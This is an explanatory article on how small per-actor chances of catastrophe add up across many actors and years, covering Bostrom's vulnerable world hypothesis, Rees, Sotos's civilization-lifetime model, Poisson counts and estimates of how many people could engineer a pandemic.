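# Cumulative catastrophe probability across many actors and repeated attempts

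## The problem: many who could cause a catastrophe, few who would

Cumulative catastrophe probability is the chance that a catastrophe happens at least once when many actors could each cause it, or when the same actors can try repeatedly. An actor is any person, group, state or AI system able to decide on its own to do something that could cause the catastrophe. Even if the chance that a given actor does so in a given year is tiny, the total can be large when there are many actors or many years. Writers on nuclear war, engineered pandemics and, more recently, AI have used this reasoning, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in the most detail.

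### Easy nukes

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), recounts how the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933, after reading that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the idea of useful nuclear energy as "moonshine". Later work showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make. Largely for that reason, only nine states had nuclear weapons when Bostrom wrote, and no terrorist group appears ever to have had one. Bostrom then imagines that anybody could set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a metal object placed between two sheets of glass.

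In Bostrom's thought experiment, secrecy would not hold for long. Szilard could not persuade colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread the secret. A government could close every university physics department, but the expelled students would wonder why, and some would work it out. Scientists abroad would discover the method independently. Confiscating the materials would also fail, because glass, metal and batteries are everywhere. Sooner or later the method would reach nihilists, extortionists and people who just want to see what happens, and cities would start to be destroyed. In the milder of Bostrom's two endings, people live without electricity or glass, under constant surveillance, and the authorities execute anyone caught with banned materials. In the harsher one, order collapses, and the fighting stops only when nobody is left who can build a bomb.

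The people in this story are no worse than those of the real 1933, but more of them have the means to cause a catastrophe. If only a handful of people have a destructive capability, it may well be that none of them would ever use it, but if everybody has it, at least one person would.

The glass-and-metal bomb is fiction, but the difficulty of building real bombs depends less on deep principle than one might think. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calculates that a kilotonne of nuclear explosive energy would cost about $50,000 if someone could convert electricity into it efficiently. The obstacle is the fissile material, not the cost of the energy. Nielsen also describes a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains, where fire is unknown. Its inhabitants would find the idea of a planet-wide blaze absurd until they had learned a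 good deal of chemistry, after which any of them could start one. These examples don't show that humans have such a discovery ahead of them, but they weaken the comforting thought that anything so easy would have happened by now, because people who understand a subject search it far better than chance does.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and no ball can be put back. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More precisely, it states that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has moved far enough out of the "semi-anarchic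 default condition". Looser versions of the hypothesis are much older. The EA Forum's entry on it traces one to a speech Bertrand Russell gave in the House of Lords in 1945, after Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is now. Bostrom gives it three features:

1. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
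2. No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, above all where states see vital security interests at stake.
3. A large population of actors has the usual human spread of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Those few are the "apocalyptic residual". Threats of punishment do little against them, because by definition they will accept the cost.

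Bostrom defines "devastation" as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50 per cent in world GDP lasting over a decade. As a share of population, 15 per cent is more than double the toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu combined. The Great Depression would not have come close, since it cut world output by perhaps 15 per cent at most, and economies soon regained most of the loss. Bostrom sets the threshold this high, though well short of human extinction, because he wants to know what would be bad enough to justify drastic changes in policing and world government.

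The easy-nukes world has what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability: a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the actions of the apocalyptic residual make devastation extremely likely. A technology that is harder to use must be more destructive to create such a vulnerability, as two of his cases show. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people must work for a year to produce one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. A well-funded terrorist group would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive, and this might not count as a Type-1 vulnerability. In "moderately easy bio-doom", the same team and amount of work produce a biological agent that can kill billions from a single point of release. Bostrom expects civilization to last only a few years in that world. He notes that al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons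 and would likely have used them.

The effort is the same in both cases, but devastation requires only one success with the pathogen and hundreds with the bombs. Each bomber would only have to destroy one city for their own reasons, without knowing of the others or agreeing with them on anything.

Bostrom's other types of vulnerability do not depend on rare motives. In Type-2a, powerful actors have strong incentives to cause destruction. He imagines a Cold War in which whichever side struck first would escape retaliation, so that ordinary fear could push either into attacking. In Type-2b, a great many people each do a little damage for ordinary gain, as emitters of greenhouse gases would if the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it is. In Type-0, responsible people carry out the normal checks but have the bad luck to set off a technology's hidden danger. The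 danger from a rare motive depends on how many actors have the power to act on it. Bostrom remarks that if only one in a million of the actors able to launch a nuclear first strike would do it, a handful of such actors is no great worry. The same proportion would be disastrous if everyone had a comparable power in their kitchen.

Bostrom calls it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but adds that on the available evidence it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. *How vulnerable is the world?* (2021), by Bostrom and van der Merwe, repeats that position almost word for word. Nielsen offers a rough opposite, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which it is extremely unlikely that anyone will attain capabilities that make the end of civilization near-inevitable, even if policing and governance stay as weak as they are. He treats the two as ends of a range with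 many positions in between, which seems right. A world in which lone actors can kill a million people each, but not a billion, would be a terrible place to live, yet it would fit neither description well.

### Why somebody would

Bostrom says it "almost follows" from the law of large numbers that someone would blow up a city if given the chance. The law is the theorem that, over enough independent trials, the share with a given outcome comes close to the probability of that outcome in a single trial. If each person has a one-in-a-million chance of being willing, a village will almost certainly contain nobody who is, but a country of fifty million will contain about fifty.

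The theorem relies on Bostrom's premise that any randomly selected person has "some small but appreciable chance" of wanting this kind of destruction. His long, deliberately varied list of reasons includes ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity. He notes that malicious hackers already act on many of the same motives, though he acknowledges that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon than would break into a computer. He also thinks the first attack would make later ones more likely, because everyone would then know that such an attack is possible.

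The argument depends on the word "appreciable". The law of large numbers does not determine how large the chance is, and if it were one in a trillion, the residual would most likely be empty. Bostrom never estimates the chance from data, though he writes in passing that it is "plausible that more than one person in a million" belongs to a residual that nothing can deter. In a conversation at the 2019 TED conference, which Amara transcribes, he said more bluntly that any population of a million people will always contain some who would use such a power.

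Bostrom's figure of one in a million gives eight thousand willing people in a world of eight billion. Killing 15 per cent of the world's population with bombs that each destroy a city of five million would take 240 bombs. So if everyone has access and every willing person succeeds, his figure could be thirty times too high and the easy-nukes world would still be past his threshold. At one in a billion, only eight cities would be destroyed. That would be the worst thing people have ever done in a single year, but the death toll alone would fall far short of devastation as he defines it. Eight willing people would still be more than enough for the pathogen that needs only one release.

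The argument rests on the assumption that the people who hold the capability are a random draw from humanity. This is reasonable when the ingredients are glass and batteries, but much less so when the capability takes years of training. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, suggests that ability and motive may even be negatively correlated. Somebody able to release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose, and so is unlikely to want mass death. Amodei worries that AI could break this link by giving a disturbed loner the expert's skill. He considers the best objection to his view to be that people who could carry out such an attack may not bother. It might infect the attacker, it does not suit the military-style fantasies of many violent people, and it could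 demand months of patience that most of them lack. Amodei finds this "very flimsy protection", since even an extremely rare motive has to appear only once.

Membership of the residual changes over time. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković complains that Bostrom pays little attention to who these people are or what made them so, and likens them to the richest one per cent, whose membership changes every year. He proposes that totalitarian regimes and ideologies produce a significant fraction of them, in which case heavy surveillance might enlarge the group it is meant to stop. His main illustration is a character in a novel by Liu Cixin, a scientist who turns against humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death, so the proposal is little more than a hypothesis. Even without it, the size of the residual depends on what happens to people and should not be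 treated as constant.

### Terror and error

People who mean no harm could also cause a catastrophe by mistake. In *A planet on the brink of oblivion* (2003), the astronomer Martin Rees imagined "millions of independent fingers on the button of a doomsday machine", where one person's irrational act, or even one person's error, could kill everyone. In the prologue of his book *Our Final Hour* (2003), which has a chapter called "Terror and Error", Rees warned that disastrous accidents, such as the unintended release of a fast-spreading pathogen, can happen even in well-regulated institutions. He doubted that the world would ever reach the point of millions of fingers, because so unstable an arrangement might be impossible to build, like a very tall house of cards. Long before then, he thought, individuals would be able to cause events on the scale of the worst terrorist attacks of the time.

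*Existential Risks*, a later conference paper by Rees, uses "bioterror" for biological attacks and "bioerror" for biological accidents. In 2021, UnHerd described a $400 bet between Rees and the psychologist Steven Pinker, which was then still unsettled. Rees wins if one incident of "bioterror or bioerror" caused a million casualties within a six-month period that began before 2021. Including both is sensible, because deaths from an accident matter as much as deaths from an attack, and a total that counts only attackers omits people who could cause a catastrophe by accident.

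The essay *Error and Terror* imagines a world without malice, in which ten billion people all want humanity to flourish but each has a doomsday button on their phone. If each person has a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of pressing it by mistake, the expected number of mistakes is a hundred, so doom is all but guaranteed. The essay argues that error may be a greater threat than terror, because everyone, including terrorists, can make mistakes, while only a few people are terrorists. But the larger group is not necessarily the more dangerous one, because someone trying to cause a catastrophe is far more likely to succeed than a careful person is to cause one by accident.

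Honest misjudgement can also cause a catastrophe, without malice or accident. Bostrom mentions the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when several well-meaning actors share a goal, judge the evidence differently, and can each act alone. If enough of them are able to take a very unwise step, such as publishing the design of a nuclear weapon, one probably will, because only one has to conclude wrongly that the benefits justify it.

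### Whose chance, and over what period

People who argue about these risks often quote a probability without saying what it is a probability of. *Error and Terror* gives a second example that helps to distinguish the possible meanings. This time only 500 people have the button, and each has a 1 per cent chance of pressing it in any given decade.

The 1 per cent is a per-actor probability, the chance that one capable actor causes the catastrophe within a stated period. The period matters because 1 per cent a decade is only about a tenth of a per cent a year. The cumulative probability is the chance that the catastrophe happens at least once, over all the actors and the whole period. Here, over ten years, it comes to 99 per cent. A reader who sees only the per-actor figure will think the risk is fairly low.

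A per-attempt probability is the chance that one attempt leads to catastrophe, where an attempt is one occasion on which an actor tries to cause a catastrophe or takes the risk of causing one. One actor may make several attempts. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and had also pursued biological and nuclear weapons, though some of these efforts may count only as the beginnings of attempts. A persistent group may be much more likely to succeed eventually than on any given attempt. Because most people never make an attempt, the per-actor probability can be tiny even when the per-attempt probability is high.

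A per-year probability is usually the chance that the catastrophe happens this year, whoever in the world causes it, given that it has not happened already. Measured per unit of time, this is called the hazard rate. Rees writes in *Our Final Hour* that a threat that looks modest from one year to the next mounts up over decades, and he reports that some experts put the cumulative risk of all-out nuclear war during the Cold War as high as 50 per cent. A yearly chance of a little under 2 per cent would produce that total over forty years.

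The 99 per cent figure also assumes independence, so that whether one person presses the button has no bearing on whether another does. Suppose instead that nobody presses it, and the only danger is a software fault with a 1 per cent chance per decade of setting off all 500 phones at once. Each phone is as dangerous as before, but the chance of doom within ten years is now 1 per cent, because the phones go off together or not at all. Where devastation takes hundreds of separate attacks, as with easy nukes, a link between actors can instead raise the risk. If the first destroyed city inspires imitators, the hundreds of attackers may come from a population in which only a few people were willing at first.

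## Combining small chances into a total

When actors behave independently, a short formula converts each actor's probability of causing a catastrophe into the cumulative probability. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 100,000 people could each release a pathogen that ends civilization, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year.

Subtracting the chance of no releases from 1 gives the chance of at least one. This is much easier than adding up the chances of exactly one release, exactly two, and so on. The symbol p stands for the per-actor probability, and n for the number of actors.

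1. One person gets through the year without releasing anything with probability 1 - p, which here is 0.999999.
2. Because people act independently, the chance that two of them both get through is (1 - p) × (1 - p), and the chance that all n of them do is (1 - p)^n.
3. Either nobody releases the pathogen or at least one person does, so the chance of at least one release is 1 - (1 - p)^n.

If each of 100,000 people has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is 9.5 per cent a year. To get this figure, we multiply together each person's chance of not causing a catastrophe, then subtract the result from one. The multiplication, and therefore the total, is valid only if the individual chances are independent.

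When p is tiny, the chance of at least one release is close to 1 - e^(-np), where e is about 2.718, so it depends almost entirely on the product np. This approximation comes from the natural logarithm of (1 - p)^n, which is n × ln(1 - p). Because ln(1 - p) equals -p - p²/2 - p³/3 and so on, and every term after the first is negligible when p is tiny, the logarithm of (1 - p)^n is close to -np. The product np is the expected number of releases, meaning the average number if the same year could run many times over. In the example it is 0.1.

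The approximation is good when np² is small, which requires each actor's own chance to be small but allows np to be large. In the example, the exact and approximate answers differ by less than one in ten million. For the 500 phone owners with a 1 per cent chance each, the exact answer is 99.34 per cent and the approximate one is 99.33. The approximation fails when a few actors are each very dangerous. For three actors with a 50 per cent chance each, the exact total is 87.5 per cent, but the approximation gives 78. The approximation is always too low, and replacing p with -ln(1 - p) makes it exact.

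If n people each have an independent chance p of causing a catastrophe, the probability of at least one catastrophe is roughly np when np is well below 1. As np grows, the probability rises more slowly towards 1. If a million people each have a one-in-a-million chance, a catastrophe is 63 per cent likely. With three million people, it is 95 per cent likely.

Bostrom writes in a note that when several actors each have some independent probability of taking an action, the probability that at least one of them takes it tends to one as the number of actors grows. This is true if every actor's chance stays above some fixed minimum greater than zero. But if the first actor has a 1 per cent chance and each later actor has half the chance of the one before, the total never passes 2 per cent, however many actors join.

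### Adding up over time

The same reasoning works for years. If p stays the same from one year to the next, a civilization survives t years with probability ((1 - p)^n)^t, or (1 - p)^(nt). Because n and t appear only as a product, the risk for a given p depends only on the number of actor-years, nt. The 100,000 people in the example accumulate a million actor-years in ten years, so they carry the same risk as a million people over one year.

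The hazard rate in the example is 0.1 per year. This is slightly more than the 9.5 per cent chance of a release within the year, because the hazard rate describes the risk at each moment if civilization has survived until then, and it may not survive the whole year. A hazard rate can exceed 1 per year. For example, a rate of 12 per year means an average wait of one month.

Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H. With a constant hazard rate, H is the rate times the number of years. If the period is divided into very short intervals, the chance of surviving each one is 1 minus the product of the hazard rate and the interval's length. Multiplying these chances together, as with actors, gives e^(-H), the chance of surviving the whole period. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore 1 - e^(-H).

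| Years | Cumulative hazard H | Chance of at least one release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 7 | 0.7 | 50% |
| 10 | 1 | 63% |
| 20 | 2 | 86% |
| 30 | 3 | 95% |
| 50 | 5 | 99.3% |

The median wait, by which time the catastrophe is as likely as not to have happened, is the logarithm of 2 (about 0.69) divided by the hazard rate, or just under 7 years. The mean wait is 1 divided by the hazard rate, or 10 years. The mean is longer because a few civilizations last for a very long time. Neither figure is a forecast of the date, because under a constant hazard rate the most likely single year for the catastrophe is the first, at 9.5 per cent. The second year has an 8.6 per cent chance and the tenth a little under 4, because the catastrophe may already have happened by then. The hazard rate does not rise as time passes, so a world that has survived seven years still has a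 median wait of about seven more.

The same calculation applies to repeated attempts. If each attempt has an independent one-in-ten chance of success, a group needs seven attempts to have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. Attempts often won't be independent, since a group may learn from a failure or go to prison after one. The per-actor probability combines how often actors try with how often an attempt succeeds. For example, a probability of one in a million per year could mean that one actor in 10,000 tries each year and one attempt in a hundred succeeds.

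Because hazards add, a short and very dangerous episode can contribute as much to the total as decades of mild danger. Bostrom notes that President Kennedy believed, looking back, that the Cuban missile crisis had between a one-in-three and a one-in-two chance of leading to nuclear war. That is a cumulative hazard of between 0.4 and 0.7 in about two weeks. A steady hazard of 2 per cent a year would take 20 to 35 years to reach the same total. Bostrom also cites an estimate by Lundgren, based on a dataset of near misses, that the superpowers had a less than even chance of avoiding nuclear war, which puts H above 0.7. He adds that other prominent scholars, including Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, think the probability was low throughout. The formula cannot be used to resolve this disagreement, because its result depends on the hazard estimates entered.

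### Sotos's model of a civilization's lifetime

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, John Sotos (2019) applied this arithmetic to whole civilizations to estimate L, the average lifetime of a civilization able to communicate across space. L is a factor in the Drake equation, which estimates how many such civilizations exist in the galaxy.

The model has two parameters. E is the number of entities (actors, in other words) able to end the civilization, and P is the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. The probability that the civilization survives y years is

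(1 - P)^(Ey).

The exponent Ey is the number of actor-years. Setting the expression equal to one half gives a median survival time of about 0.7/(EP). The mean survival time is 1/(-E × ln(1 - P)). Since -ln(1 - P) is always slightly larger than P, the mean is slightly below 1/(EP), and Sotos therefore concludes that L is less than 1/(EP). In the running example, the 100,000 people have an EP of 0.1 per year, so their civilization has a median lifetime of about 7 years and a mean just below 10.

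In one of Sotos's cases, 10,000 entities each have an annual chance of 10^-7, or one in ten million, of ending their civilization. Over ten years, that makes 100,000 actor-years and a cumulative hazard of 0.01, or about a 1 per cent chance that the civilization ends. The median survival time is about 700 years. If the number of entities with access rises a hundredfold to one million, each one's annual chance must also fall a hundredfold, to 10^-9 or one in a billion, to keep the ten-year risk at 1 per cent.

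An annual chance of one in a billion per person is a demanding standard. Bostrom's rough figure is that one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. If each of them acts once in fifty years, the annual chance for a randomly chosen person is one in fifty million, twenty times too high. As Amodei points out, highly trained people seldom want mass death, so the chance would be lower for experts. To meet the standard, it would have to be twenty times lower, and the million people in question would have to remain experts.

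The relation can also be used in reverse, to find what a forecast implies. Bostrom expects his "moderately easy bio-doom" world to last only a few years. If "a few" means a median of three, EP must be about 0.23 per year. If each capable five-person team had a one-in-a-million chance of going through with it each year, there would have to be about 230,000 such teams. With only a thousand teams, each would need an annual chance of about one in 4,300. A reader who finds both combinations implausible has reason to doubt the forecast.

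Sotos keeps E and P constant and treats the actors as independent. He also assumes that civilization ends once any entity acts, so P must be the chance of destroying civilization, which is much lower than the chance of trying. If only one attempt in a hundred succeeded, using the chance of trying as P would make the median lifetime a hundred times too short. If access to the technology is growing, keeping E constant makes the estimated lifetime too long, because the hazard rate rises with time.

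Sotos estimates the number of capable people from PubMed, the database of biomedical papers, and calculates that human civilization has a median survival time of decades to centuries, even on optimistic assumptions about how people behave. A median of 70 years corresponds to an EP of 1 per cent a year, and a median of 700 years to 0.1 per cent.

He then extends the model to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans see no sign of other civilizations although the galaxy seems to have had ample room and time for them. He finds that only one civilization in 10^24 remains after 80 times the median survival time. Each civilization has a one-in-two chance of surviving each median period, so its chance of surviving 80 in a row is one in 2^80, or about one in 1.2 × 10^24. If every civilization develops advanced biotechnology before it settles other stars, almost none would last long enough to be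 visible.

This conclusion is much more fragile than the estimate for the next few decades because it depends on the hazard staying constant for 80 median lifetimes in every civilization. If one civilization in a million eliminated its hazard early on, about one in a million would survive indefinitely, 10^18 times as many as Sotos's figure implies.

### Cooper's 8,000 years

Joshua Cooper had made a similar argument in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013). He argues that every community of organisms that reaches its space-faring age will almost immediately use its computers to reverse-engineer its own genetic chemistry, and will then destroy itself when some individual designs "an omnicidal pathogen", one that kills everyone.

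Sotos reports that Cooper assumed a population of 10^10, an annual chance of 10^-7 that any given person causes a release, and a mortality of 50 per cent, and that he found a mean span of 8,000 years. At first sight, that span seems far too long for these inputs. Ten billion people at one in ten million each would produce about a thousand releases a year, so the first would come after about nine hours on average and kill half of humanity. In Sotos's model, where a single release ends the civilization, the mean lifetime with these inputs would also be about nine hours.

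One possible reconciliation is that the attackers die along with everyone else. The first release leaves five billion people, so the average wait for the next is twice as long, and it doubles again after each further release. Ten releases would take roughly a year and cut the population to about ten million. By the 23rd, about 8,400 years would have passed on average and about 1,200 people would be left. This is close to the reported 8,000 years, although the calculation ignores births and may not be the one Cooper made. If it is, then 8,000 years is the time until the last small band of people disappears. The Drake equation needs the lifetime of the technical civilization, which would have collapsed within months.

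Anyone using the 8,000-year figure should therefore first check in Cooper's paper what counts as the end and what the 50 per cent refers to, since a pathogen that kills half the people it infects is not omnicidal. The figure is also misleading when quoted alone, because it makes a thousand mass killings a year sound like a slow danger.

### When one act is not enough

No single use of Cooper's half-lethal pathogen, or of the easy nukes in Bostrom's thought experiment, destroys civilization. The chance of devastation is therefore the chance that enough acts happen to cause it, rather than the chance of at least one act.

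The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible count when a great many actors each have a small, independent chance. If m is the expected number of events, the chance of exactly k events is

e^(-m) × m^k / k!

where k! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to k. For k = 0 the expression reduces to e^(-m), the chance of no event at all, so the formula for a single fatal act is a special case of this one.

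Suppose that a million people are able to destroy a city, and that each has a one-in-10,000 chance of doing so during some period. The expected number of destroyed cities is 100, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, or 10. The count would fall between 80 and 120 about 95% of the time, and the chance of fewer than 50 destroyed cities is about one in 85 million. A large number of rare decisions, each of them unpredictable, can therefore add up to a predictable amount of destruction. Bostrom's statement that, with an easy enough technology, a large number of moderately harmful incidents "would be almost certain to occur" rests on the same calculation.

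A hundred cities would still be fewer than the roughly 240 needed to meet Bostrom's threshold for devastation. The chance of reaching 240 is very sensitive to the per-actor probability.

| Chance per person, with a million able people | Expected number of destroyed cities | Chance of at least 1 | Chance of at least 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 | 63% | practically 0 |
| 100 in a million | 100 | practically 100% | practically 0 |
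| 200 in a million | 200 | practically 100% | 0.3% |
| 240 in a million | 240 | practically 100% | 51% |
| 300 in a million | 300 | practically 100% | more than 99.9% |

Raising the rate from 200 to 300 in a million takes devastation from very unlikely to almost certain. The same 50 per cent increase would raise the chance of a catastrophe that needs only one release from 9.5 to 14 per cent. The results differ because the spread in the number of cities grows only with the square root of the expected number. At 240 expected cities, the spread is about 15, or 6 per cent of the total, so the outcome is almost certain even when the threshold is only slightly above or below the expected number.

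This makes arguments about easy nukes look more decisive than they are. The model gives a clear yes or no for any given per-actor probability, but nobody knows that probability to within a factor of ten, let alone one and a half. The near-certainties in the last column also depend on the assumption that attacks are independent. If one attack inspires others, the number of attacks will vary much more than the Poisson distribution implies.

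The timing is also easier to predict with easy nukes. If the million people destroyed 100 cities a year, they would destroy the 240th after about 2.4 years, give or take two months. For a single fatal release, the standard deviation of the waiting time equals the mean, so the date is nearly impossible to predict even when the hazard rate is known exactly. People living with easy nukes would also see the total rising and have some time to react. With the one-release pathogen, the first success would be the catastrophe itself, and a record of no successes gives little warning.

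### Where the arithmetic goes wrong

The simplest mistake is to add the probabilities. For a 9.5 per cent chance each year, adding gives 95 per cent after ten years, which is too high, and more than 100 per cent after eleven, which is impossible. The sum is too high because it counts outcomes with two releases twice. Hazards and expected numbers of events can be added. A sum of 3 means three expected releases, if civilization could continue after the first, and corresponds to a 95 per cent chance of at least one. Adding probabilities makes little difference when the total is small. Ten actors with a 0.1 per cent chance each have a total chance of 0.996 per cent, close to the 1 per cent that adding gives.

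Mixing up time periods is a more serious mistake, and an easy one to miss because a percentage looks the same whether it refers to a year or a century. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, for example, gives an annual probability of 0.15 per cent for an epidemic caused by a lone attacker, which might rise to 1.0 per cent with a certain amount of help from AI. If these annual probabilities stayed constant for a century, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be 14 per cent without AI and 63 per cent with it. Comparing the 14 per cent per century without AI to the 1.0 per cent per year with it would wrongly suggest that AI reduces the risk.

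Converting a cumulative probability back to an annual rate means first turning it into a cumulative hazard, then dividing by the number of years. For a 63 per cent probability over 100 years, the cumulative hazard is -ln(1 - 0.63), or about 1, which gives a rate of about 1 per cent a year. Dividing 63 per cent directly by 100 gives 0.63 per cent a year, which is more than a third too low.

Any hazard rate that stays above a fixed positive minimum makes the catastrophe certain in the long run, but it is a mistake to read "eventually certain" as "soon". Knowing that somebody will do it eventually tells us almost nothing about when. In Sotos's case of 10,000 entities, each with a one-in-ten-million chance per year, the cumulative probability reaches 99 per cent only after 4,600 years. If all eight billion people had the means and each had a one-in-a-trillion chance per year, the median wait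 would be 87 years. At one in a billion, it would be about a month.

A hazard may also be temporary. Bostrom describes vulnerabilities that open when someone discovers a dangerous technique and close when a protective technology makes the damage tolerable. If a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year lasts for fifty years and then disappears, the total probability reaches just under 5 per cent and stops rising.

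## Estimating how many actors there are and how likely each is to act

The formulas for combining small risks need two inputs: the number of actors, and the chance that each one causes the catastrophe. Nobody can look these up for something that has never happened, so an analyst has to build them from smaller quantities that are easier to judge. A sensible order is:

1. Define the event.
2. Decide who counts as an independent actor, and count them.
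3. Estimate what share of people get through each stage on the way to a catastrophe. They must have the skill, have the motive, try, succeed, and do damage on a catastrophic scale.
4. Allow for actors who try more than once.

### Defining the event

The probability of a catastrophe depends heavily on how many deaths the definition requires. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* illustrates this with a rough calculation based on past studies of chemical and biological terrorism, in which an attack with ten times the casualties was about a third as likely. If the same ratio holds at every scale (a power law), about one attack in 1,000 kills more than a million people, and one in 70,000 kills more than five billion. The calculation then assumes that there is one attack a year and that a tenth of the attacks killing more than five billion would lead to extinction. This gives an annual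 chance of extinction of about 1.4 in a million. On these figures, using the rate of attacks as the rate of extinction would overstate the risk by a factor of 700,000.

The paper rightly calls this extrapolation "naive". Its example of an attack with more than 1,000 casualties is Aum Shinrikyo's Tokyo sarin attack, which killed thirteen people and injured thousands, according to *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023). Treating casualties as deaths makes the estimate too high. But sarin does not spread from person to person, so a record that includes such weapons may make the estimate for a contagious virus far too low.

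### Counting the actors

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, Sotos counts an entity only if it has the "full stack", meaning it can both obtain the weapon and deliver enough of it to end civilization. He estimates that E, the number of such entities, is only about 2 for nuclear weapons (the leaders of the United States and Russia), even though the designs are comparatively well known. Thousands of people build and guard those arsenals but don't decide whether to use them. FJehn (2026) points out in *Who shapes global risk?* that the American president can order a nuclear strike without any adviser's consent.

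The analyst should count separate decisions, any one of which could cause the event. Five people count as five actors if each could make a pathogen alone, but as one actor if they must all cooperate to make it. The count is harder when outsiders can provoke an actor into causing the event. Kallenborn and Ackerman, for example, describe how hackers might fake an incoming missile attack and so provoke leaders into a real launch. An analyst can add such hackers as extra actors, but must then exclude the launches they provoke from the leaders' own probabilities to avoid counting the same war twice.

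Nobody has a comparable short list for biotechnology, so Sotos searched PubMed for papers from 2008 to 2015 indexed under "genetic techniques". After he removed letters, news and other non-scientific items, 585,004 papers remained, with about 1.56 million different author names. About 180,000 of those names appeared on five or more papers.

Sotos uses these figures as a stand-in for the number of people who could exploit a genetic technique that nobody has yet described. They are an upper limit on the number of people with the necessary skill, and the number of capable attackers must be far lower. An author may have contributed statistics or patient samples without doing any of the experiment. Someone who is excellent at one procedure may be unable to do the rest, which is often why a paper has a dozen authors. Laboratory skill also does not include growing an agent in quantity, releasing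 it effectively or avoiding the police. Sotos says that the number of people actually engineering artificial organisms is "certainly far smaller".

He calls the 180,000 a maximum for the narrower reason that some people publish under more than one name. But the count also misses people, because it treats two people with the same name as one and leaves out technicians and company scientists who never publish. The ceiling is therefore not strict, but the people wrongly included almost certainly outnumber those missed. Sotos uses 10,000 actors for his own forecasts, a number he thinks a few innovations could quickly produce. He gets his case of a million actors by imagining 200,000 hospitals worldwide, each with about five people who engineer viruses to treat cancer patients.

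Esvelt (2022), in *Delay, Detect, Defend*, uses a different method to estimate that about 30,000 people could follow the simplest existing instructions for assembling a virus from synthetic DNA, a much more specific task than the one Sotos had in mind. The United States has awarded about 2,500 virology doctorates in twenty years. At least three times as many scientists in more common fields, such as bioengineering, also work with viruses, which brings the total to 10,000. The country trains about a third of the world's scientists of this kind, so the worldwide total is about 30,000.

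None of the 30,000 could have started a pandemic this way when Esvelt wrote, because nobody had identified a virus likely to cause one. He expected thousands of people to gain the ability as soon as someone published the genome of such a virus. The number of capable actors can therefore go from zero to thousands in a day without anyone becoming more skilled.

Sceptics doubt that reading published methods is enough to enable someone to carry them out. *Dual-Use Research and Technological Diffusion* cites interviews in which the group that synthesised poliovirus indicated that repeating the work is slow and very difficult, even for virologists who know the system. Esvelt answers that step-by-step protocols now exist largely to remove the need for tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice. He says a typical advance comes within reach of undergraduates after about five years and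 of high-school students after 12 or 13. Both sides may be right about different techniques, so an estimate of skill should be specific to a technique and a year.

### Multiplying through the stages

For a randomly chosen person, the chance of causing the catastrophe in a given year is

P(skill) × P(motive, given skill) × P(tries, given both) × P(succeeds, given a try) × P(catastrophic scale, given success).

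If the count of actors already includes only skilled people, the first factor drops out. Leaving it in would apply the same filter twice.

The probability of motive has to be estimated among people who have the skill, because multiplying population averages can give a very wrong answer even when each average is correct. Suppose that one person in a thousand could make a dangerous pathogen, and that one in a million would want to use it. Multiplying these averages gives one person in a billion with both skill and motive, or eight people in the world. But if motive is a hundred times rarer among skilled people than in the general population, for the reasons Amodei gives, the expected number is 0.08, and most likely nobody has both.

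Skill and motive can also go together more often than the averages suggest, since experts may be less likely to want a plague but much more likely to think of making one. Righetti's model in *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates skill and the chance of trying separately for each group of people. The yearly chance of trying to make a virus is about 0.3 in a million for biologists with a doctorate and laboratory training, 0.03 in a million for people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and 0.01 in a million for everyone else.

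Some people also acquire the skill because they have the motive. Esvelt suggests that a modern counterpart to the Unabomber, a former mathematics professor who wanted to bring down industrial civilization, would probably seek training in virology. Esvelt's main example of someone with both the skill and the motive is Seiichi Endo, a graduate-trained virologist who joined Aum Shinrikyo in 1987, started its biological weapons programme in 1990 and reportedly tried to obtain Ebola virus.

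In Asterisk's interview *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic*, Esvelt put the chance that somebody would release a newly identified pandemic virus at between 0.5 and 3 per cent a year. Spread over 30,000 capable people, that is between one in six million and one in a million per person per year. He said the figure is hard to judge because he knows of only one person in history, Endo, who would definitely do it today if he had the knowledge. With so little to go on, the same method would have produced an estimate close to zero if Endo had never met the cult, and double the estimate if there had been a second person like him.

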